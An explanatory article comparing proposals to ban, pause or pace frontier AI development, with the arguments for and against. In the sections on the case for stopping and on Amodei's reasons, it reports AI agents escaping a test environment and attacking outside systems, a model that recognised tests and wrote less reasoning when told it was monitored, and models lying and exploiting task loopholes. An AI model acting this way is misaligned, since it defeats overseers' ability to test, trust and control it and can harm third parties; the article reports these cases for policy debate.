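# A global ban on further AI development: whether it could work, what the time would buy, and what people would still do and learn

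## What a ban on further AI development would mean

A global ban on further AI development is a proposed agreement under which governments would forbid anyone to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than it already is, while people could keep using existing systems. No such agreement exists. The idea attracts people who think that AI far more capable than humans could escape human control. It also attracts people who worry about what would be left for humans to do, or bother learning, if machines did everything better.

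That second worry leads to a ban in one of the four possible futures for work and schooling described in *The Future of AI in Education* (Hamilton, Wiliam and Hattie, 2023). The three education researchers set out these futures nine months after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. In this one, policymakers in the United States, the European Union and China become alarmed at the prospect of machines with values of their own. The major powers agree at a global conference to ban all future development of AI, so the technology stays at the level it has reached. Systems that companies have already built might be exempt if they have satisfactory guardrails, and students could go on learning with them.

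The three did not think this likely. The treaties they looked to as precedents often took five years or more to negotiate, and on one estimate AI was growing ten times more capable every year, which would make it 100,000 times more capable by the time a treaty was signed. It is hard to say what a 100,000-fold gain in capability would mean, but the mismatch in speed is real. They also doubted that a ban would hold. OpenAI had fewer than 400 staff and had reportedly spent about $100 million on GPT-4, its best model at the time, so many private funds could pay for a rival, and nobody would detect the work as seismologists detect a nuclear test. The only means of control they saw was the supply of computer chips, which depended on five organisations. They expected that even a signed treaty would do more to keep advanced AI away from the public than to stop companies developing it in private.

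They did want a slowdown, to leave time for better regulation (they attached 13 recommendations) and for a public debate about which future to choose. If a ban somehow came about, they thought it would be fairly good for education. People would stay in charge and would still need advanced skills to make good decisions, so they would still have a reason to go to school.

Their other futures all assume that AI keeps improving. In the "fake work" future, AI can do most or all jobs, but governments make companies keep people on in nominal roles. In the transhumanist future, people upgrade their brains with implants or gene editing to keep up. In the last, people leave the economy to the machines and live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Wiliam, Hattie and Hamilton (2023) called all four paths, including the ban, problematic in *What will the rise of AI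 really mean for schools?*, a short version for the education magazine Tes.

The ban is vague. In one passage of the working paper, governments forbid any future development. On the next page, the aim is to stop companies releasing ever more powerful models "into the wild". In the Tes article, governments might act by restricting the supply of hardware. These policies differ in what they prohibit. For example, a company could train a much stronger model without releasing it, which would break a ban on development but not a ban on release.

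### How AI gets better

Part of the difficulty is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, improves by several routes at once.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion). For initial training, developers gather a huge body of text and break it into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*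 (2026).

Developers then train the model further by trial and reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Developers used this method heavily to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one scale. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

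Reinforcement learning's share of the speed-up is a little less certain than those two numbers suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and claims only that the two roughly coincide. Even so, a ban drafted in 2023 to cover only initial training would have left developers free to use reinforcement learning, which became the faster route to progress a year later.

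Some improvement needs no new training. A reasoning model tends to answer better when it works longer on a question, which uses more computing power. Even without further training, a model's score therefore depends on how much computing someone is willing to pay for. Companies now offer this as a setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an "effort" control that governs how much the model thinks, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared its own model at a setting called "xhigh" with a rival at maximum, IBTimes UK reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

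Another route is new algorithms, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute (computing power). Scher and colleagues discuss these at length because they weaken any limit on the size of training runs. If developers keep finding better methods, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Better chips make every other route cheaper. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these routes led to an improvement. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and better methods, better chips or more training could each account for part of that.

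AI has also begun to speed up its own improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives this as the first of two reasons for slowing down. It also complicates any plan to stop development but leave existing systems alone, because those systems are now among the main tools of development.

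So "further development" could cover almost anything. OpenAI sells a version of Astra configured for lawyers that does better at legal work than the general model. This could count as a new capability or as a new use of an old one. The same is true of a faster chip that lets last year's model run for longer on each problem at the same price. Hamilton and colleagues looked forward to new tutoring and marking tools built on the frozen models, so they evidently did not mean to forbid everything, but they never specified what the ban would cover.

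### What a proposal has to settle

An agreement to stop further AI development has to specify what it forbids, whom it binds and what ends it. The common labels (ban, moratorium, pause) mostly concern how it ends. A ban has no set end, a moratorium lasts until stated conditions are met, and a pause runs for a limited time. People use all three terms loosely, and the label alone gives little information about what companies could still do.

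The 2023 scenario has the broadest ban, which covers all future AI development. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) as an extinction risk. Their draft agreement limits the amount of computation used in training, which an inspector could measure. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller ones. Better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within these limits, so the draft also restricts some AI research. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, so developers would have to train new models with much less computation than they have already used, while existing models stayed in use.

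A much narrower ban would cover only superintelligence. In October 2025 many scientists and public figures, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence call for one. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025) gives the wording. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, but the signatories meant the term in its narrower sense. On its face, their proposal would let companies keep making AI more capable up to the threshold of superintelligence, wherever that threshold is. Scher and colleagues set a conservative limit because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training would reach dangerous capabilities.

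The proposals differ on whom an agreement would bind. The 2025 statement names no parties, while the 2023 scenario includes all the major powers. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that adds as many countries as possible and puts pressure on those that stay out. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

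A ban can look like two different policies depending on when readers expect it to end. The 2025 statement would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, together with "strong public buy-in". One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described this as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, as Castanet reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025). Both readings are fair. The statement amounts to a safety requirement if you expect researchers to show within a few years that they can control superintelligence, and to a permanent ban if you think they never will. By the definitions above it is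 a moratorium on superintelligence, though it leaves open who would decide when these conditions were met.

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement is also a moratorium. It would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project proposed something similar in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, the United States and China would pause the training of frontier models until alignment had progressed enough. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Later in 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts also asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

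Pacing is a different kind of proposal because training continues. Amodei defines it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He proposes extending it in steps. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators access, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek global coordination, including with authoritarian states. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable.

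In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement that asked for less than a ban. They wanted the US government to help develop ways to slow AI later if necessary, but did not propose slowing the models of that time (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, 2026).

Pacing AI development also requires a way to measure its speed, which raises the problem of defining "development" again in another form. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* (2026) that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity means a better model. But a base model has only been through initial training, so this measure would miss gains from later training by trial and reward, or from letting the model think longer.

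| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban (Hamilton and colleagues' scenario) | All future development; existing systems may be exempt | All major powers | Nothing set |
| Moratorium (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI research | A coalition under US and Chinese leadership, eventually as many countries as possible | Developers can build superintelligence safely |
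| Superintelligence ban (2025 statement) | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
| Pacing (Amodei) | Advancing faster than safety work and outside checks allow | One company, then those in democracies, then other states if possible | Nothing set; training never stops |

### Where a freeze would stop AI now

A freeze in December 2026 would lock in Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (AI workers, each with part of the job) for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026)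 recounts that in November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A freeze would also lock in the models' weaknesses. Fable 5.2 scored only 51.4% on a test of ordinary business workflows, and Mowshowitz still finds AI remarkably bad at writing. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025, scores 138. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 puts Fable 5.2 at 174, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. Their 36-point lead over GPT-4.5 is about three times GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4.

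Hamilton and colleagues imagined stopping at "GPT-4.5", at a time when the name meant only the next modest step after GPT-4. They feared that the world might reach "ChatGPT-6 or 7" before governments managed to act, and they were right at least about the number. A ban could not return AI to the level they had in mind. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run, scored about as well as GPT-4.5 a month before GPT-4.5 came out, and nobody can recall the copies. The three wrote that people would remain in control under a ban, but they were picturing a much weaker technology than the one a ban would now preserve.

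## The case for stopping until AI can be built safely

Hamilton and colleagues described a ban as something governments might do out of fear, but others argue that governments should impose one. The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. Similar cases come from Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States, and from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former minister who sits in the House of Lords.

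The idea gained its widest support through the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 71,000 people have signed it, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

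Most of these people rely on some version of the same argument:

1. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control.
3. If people lose control, they may never get it back.
4. No company or country can solve the problem by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on.
5. So governments must stop everyone, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely.

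### How well the premises hold up

The companies are open about premise 1. Miotti, writing in *Persuasion* in June 2026, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the company "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wanting to build superintelligence doesn't mean they can, and companies that need investors have a reason to sound confident. This objection was stronger in 2023, before AI began proving famous theorems and doing part of the work of AI research. But Miotti fears a system that could overpower a government, and a system could be superhuman at mathematics and still be nowhere near able to do that.

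The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Its supporters point out that training sets a model's billions of parameters automatically, so nobody can find the model's goals among them and edit them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues add that companies have tried hard to solve much easier problems and failed. Users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

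Events in 2026 gave advocates of stopping more evidence. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. Checking models before release has also become harder. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes safety tests of OpenAI's Astra, which recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

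One can object that all of this concerns present models, often in artificial conditions. Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in July in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. But according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*, the company had switched off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for testing. The article also attributes the incidents partly to badly configured test environments, which engineers can fix.

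A more ambitious objection is that people could use AI to control AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI systems as monitors and keeping trustworthy systems ahead of untrustworthy ones. But Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* explains that Barak also thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. Barak thinks his proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he does not know how to set one. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first human-level systems could solve alignment quickly. Systems capable enough to solve it might be too dangerous to build, and researchers would have to trust them to do the work honestly.

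It seems fair to say that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. It is much less clear whether researchers could learn how while development continues. Miotti sometimes avoids this question by defining superintelligence as uncontrollable. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, from September 2026, describes it as swarms of AI systems "which no human can control". That definition makes premise 2 trivially true, and the dispute becomes whether AI far more capable than people has to be uncontrollable.

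The argument for premise 3 is that a superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, such as cyberattacks, mass unemployment and even new biological weapons, but it could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a December 2025 report from Britain's AI Security Institute that warned of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The institute described this as a worst case, so the report supports the claim that permanent loss of control is possible but does not show how likely it is.

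*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, dismisses the takeover story as a science fiction trope. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the sentence becomes. The same AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a universal vaccine, and stopping development might forfeit that protection. This is a real drawback, especially under MIRI's agreement, which would hold back all large general-purpose models. It matters less for a ban on superintelligence alone, since vaccine research may not need superintelligence. Swapping the words does not show which outcome is more likely, and MIRI has not shown this either. Scher and colleagues offer what they call general intuitions about why alignment is hard, and say that a full defence is outside the scope of their paper.

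Good evidence supports premise 4. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because it would go on with or without him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

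"We can't stop unless they do" is also a convenient belief for a company. OpenAI briefly paused its largest training run in 2026 to tighten security, so companies can do some things alone. Some supporters of a halt think they should do much more, and this became a public quarrel in November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander wants a global pause but opposes telling careful companies and their employees to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He argues that if the global pause never comes, their stopping alone would leave the world worse prepared to survive the race. Mowshowitz answers, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that you need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. They disagree about what a worried engineer should do now, though both would prefer that governments stop everyone.

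The four premises above justify a ban only if it would also work and its drawbacks would be smaller than the danger it removes. Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on a very narrow supply chain and on data centres that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is far worse.

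MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement opens by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction the default if governments do not step in. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is the better argument, because many more people can accept its starting point. It still requires that a ban would reduce the risk, which it might not do if it merely moved the work to a secret laboratory.

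### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Common Dreams reported that the post had 153 million views in 36 hours.

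A few hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said the risk from current models is low. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that he worries instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and that this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at the company, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

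It is tempting to treat "more than 10%" as a measurement. But nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to count the disasters, and Hubinger gave no calculation. The figure is a personal degree of belief, and other people's figures often describe different events:

| Source | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
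| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI ends humanity within thirty years |
| Amodei | 10 to 25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | 38% of them say at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, if AI comes to outperform people at every task |

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives Hinton's figure, and the last two are in Scher and colleagues' paper. Averaging the figures would make little sense. Most of the researchers surveyed put the chance below 10%. People at AI companies probably differ from other experts, because they are more likely to believe that AI will become extremely powerful, and some of the most worried people refuse to work there.

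These estimates show that fear of extinction is common among people who know the technology well, including some who profit from it, so it is hard to dismiss the danger as an outsiders' fantasy. The estimates cannot show that the true chance is closer to 10% than to 1%, and they do not measure how much a ban would reduce it.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage. He runs the relevant research, so he should know whether a plan exists, and the admission embarrasses his employer. Coxon's testimony is more limited. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he is less likely to have been trying to raise the company's value. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was predicting that competition would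 lead companies to do so.

### Where supporters of a halt disagree

Supporters disagree about whether and when a ban should end. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently. Hunt wants a prohibition "for the foreseeable future", and Miotti names no condition for lifting one. MIRI suggests several conditions, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems and a globally monitored project to build the technology cautiously.

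The October 2025 signatories also require strong public support before the prohibition is lifted, so proof of safety alone would not end it. That support is lacking now. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the call, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have stretched a different result, that only 5% support the current unregulated development.

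They also disagree about what to ban. Miotti would prohibit only superintelligence and regards other AI as vital for defence, science and the economy. A ban this narrow needs a definition that separates superintelligence from what companies already sell. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the Sanders bill's own sponsors describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would forbid. MIRI's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by limiting training well before superintelligence, but it would also forbid many models that would have been harmless.

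Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text of the broadest demand, which more than 60 civil society organisations and experts made on 29 September 2026. They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI at once, and companies to stop deploying it. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, which presumably includes the best models now on sale. If so, their moratorium would remove systems that the 2023 scenario, MIRI and Miotti would all leave in use.

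These organisations mention extinction, but most of their complaints are about present harms: mass fraud, surveillance, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth and power. Their five conditions for lifting the moratorium reflect this: independent certification, disclosure of safety spending and incidents, legal liability for harm to human rights and the environment, a ban on uncontrollable capabilities, and strict controls in sectors such as health and finance.

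The difference in motive would matter a great deal once a halt began. If researchers solved alignment in five years, MIRI would lose its main reason for the halt. The civil society groups would still have much of their case, because a perfectly obedient AI can still run a surveillance system or replace a junior clerk. MIRI, in turn, would still want to know how anyone could certify a superintelligence as safe, even if governments passed every liability and disclosure law on the list.

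### Why they think slowing down is not enough

The resignation also increased support for the rival idea of pacing. Amodei published his proposal a few days after Coxon left, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon endorsed it. Miotti wrote that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Building superintelligence more slowly does not help if nobody can control it once it exists.

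That claim is too strong because it assumes that nobody learns anything along the way. Suppose companies would reach superintelligence in three years at today's pace, and researchers need five years to learn to control it. Halving the pace would give researchers six years, which is enough. If they need ten, six is too few, and only a rule that makes companies wait until researchers have learned to control it would help. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Scher and colleagues accept that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they would not count on it.

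Supporters of slowing also want time to set up oversight. The Korea Times article lists ways to detect secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents, most of which a ban would need too. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the US government should prepare now to slow AI later, rather than slow it now, because slowing has serious downsides and the danger may turn out to be smaller than it looks. Some people who want a prohibition also welcome pacing. In his *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing but said that the situation requires more. Coxon hoped for pacing agreements and thought that a temporary ban on improving models might also be necessary.

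MIRI has a better objection to slowing AI development than Miotti's. A plan to go slowly and stop when AI becomes dangerous requires someone to recognise when that happens, and Scher and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to predict when a model will gain a dangerous capability. If developers notice only after training the model, governments would have to control everyone who could run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling the few companies able to train it.

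## The case for slowing down so that rules and safety work can catch up

People who want to slow AI down mostly accept that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. They think researchers could learn how, and governments could write decent rules, if AI stopped advancing faster than their work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that make advanced AI safer, along with progress in safety research and better ways of judging risk. Restraint does little good without the other two, so a lot depends on how people would use the extra time. In 2023, supporters of a slowdown mostly wanted to use it to write rules. By 2026, the best-known proposal came from the head of an AI company, who mostly wanted to use it for research.

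### What people asked for in 2023

The first of the 13 recommendations from Hamilton and colleagues is to assume that AI able to do every complex human task better and more cheaply than people might be only two years away. They meant this as a precaution, not a forecast. The other twelve are rules and institutions, and the three introduce the whole list as a way to slow AI's advance while the public chooses a future. Much of it would do little to slow AI:

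| What they recommend | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|
| License companies before they develop or release AI | Yes, if regulators refuse or delay licences |
| Set up an international coordinating body and national regulators | Only if these gain power over training |
| Approve applications, according to risk, before the public can use them | Indirectly, by delaying the income that pays for new models |
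| Require consent for the use of data, and audit training for bias | Perhaps a little, by limiting what developers can train on |
| Keep students from unrestricted use until trials are complete, and let parents and schools audit how children use AI | No |
| Make AI systems disclose that they are AI and, where possible, explain their decisions | Hardly |
| Make distributors remove falsehoods and libels quickly | No |
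| Monitor the effects of AI, and penalise companies that break the rules | Only by enforcing the other rules |

A company could label its chatbots, ask for parents' permission and delete libels promptly while still training a far stronger model every few months. Licensing is the only recommendation that clearly applies to development itself, and its effect would depend on how strict the regulators were. The three compare it to licensing makers of drugs, guns, cars and food. Drug regulators hold products back for years, but licensed car makers still bring out new models all the time. The three do not say what an AI company would have to prove to get a licence.

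Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had made a more direct request in an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. Policymakers would work on regulators, audits and liability for harm, much the same list as Hamilton and colleagues drew up that summer. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

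No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. In July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Governments did start to act. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and by then companies had trained several models stronger than GPT-4.

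Dario Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" by comparison.

This objection is reasonable when the pause is for alignment research, but much weaker when it is for making rules, because nobody needs a powerful model to set up a licensing office. Amodei himself now complains that laws take a long time to pass while AI moves quickly. If legislators had started in earnest in 2023, they would have had three more years.

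### Amodei's reasons for slowing down now

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since published evidence on the first point. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic withheld much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models have improved. So Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, but it is less clear how much of the acceleration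 comes from AI.

Amodei concedes that the July attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about agents that are just as misaligned and more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might turn much of the internet into a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own guess, but even people who doubt superintelligence could find it alarming.

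His main claim about time is that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to advance alignment. He does not explain how he arrived at a year or two, and he says that progress would still seem fast. Similarly, Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing in 2026, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to an exchange recorded in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. For some supporters, then, slowing down means that AI progress would still speed up, but by less than it otherwise would.

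### The three steps

The first of Amodei's three steps is to put outside evaluators inside each frontier company. At Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei thinks the other steps depend on this one, since companies will not hold back for long if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same.

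The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products look like a cartel. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei therefore wants the government to grant an antitrust waiver, and he wants companies to start on voluntary standards in the meantime.

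The third step is coordination with China. Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A shared limit on AI self-improvement might come later. The most ambitious agreement would be a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be hard to verify. He would also keep advanced chips from China, so that the American lead grows over the next three to five years and leaves more room to negotiate.

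The New Indian Express objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims may conflict less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They copy methods that American companies have already proved, and train on the outputs of American models. If the Americans slowed down, there would be less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

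Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei within 48 hours. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk committed to nothing. Governments were less supportive. Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though a White House accord later recommended steps similar to those Amodei wanted companies to take.

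### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei followed this with an outline for American legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles:

1. Companies assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when their own staff begin to use it, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
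2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies observe a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.
5. The government blocks any model that passes certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not suggest any values.

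The argument for a speed limit is that AI could accelerate its own development. When a company finishes a model that is better at AI research, it can start using it the same day to develop the next one. The next model arrives sooner and is better still at research, so the one after it also comes sooner. At the extreme, AI would build its own successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and says AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon.

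He would therefore make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait. During the wait, the company could use the new model for safety work but would have to continue its other research with the older one. The AI doing that research would always be somewhat behind the best AI, and people would have two or three months to study each new model before it helped build another.

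One advantage of a waiting period is that nobody has to measure how fast AI is improving. An embedded evaluator could check which model the researchers used, and when. But somebody still has to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and whether a given experiment is for safety or for capability. An experiment on better ways to make a model follow instructions, for example, could easily be both.

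Anthropic is trying a shorter slowdown. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

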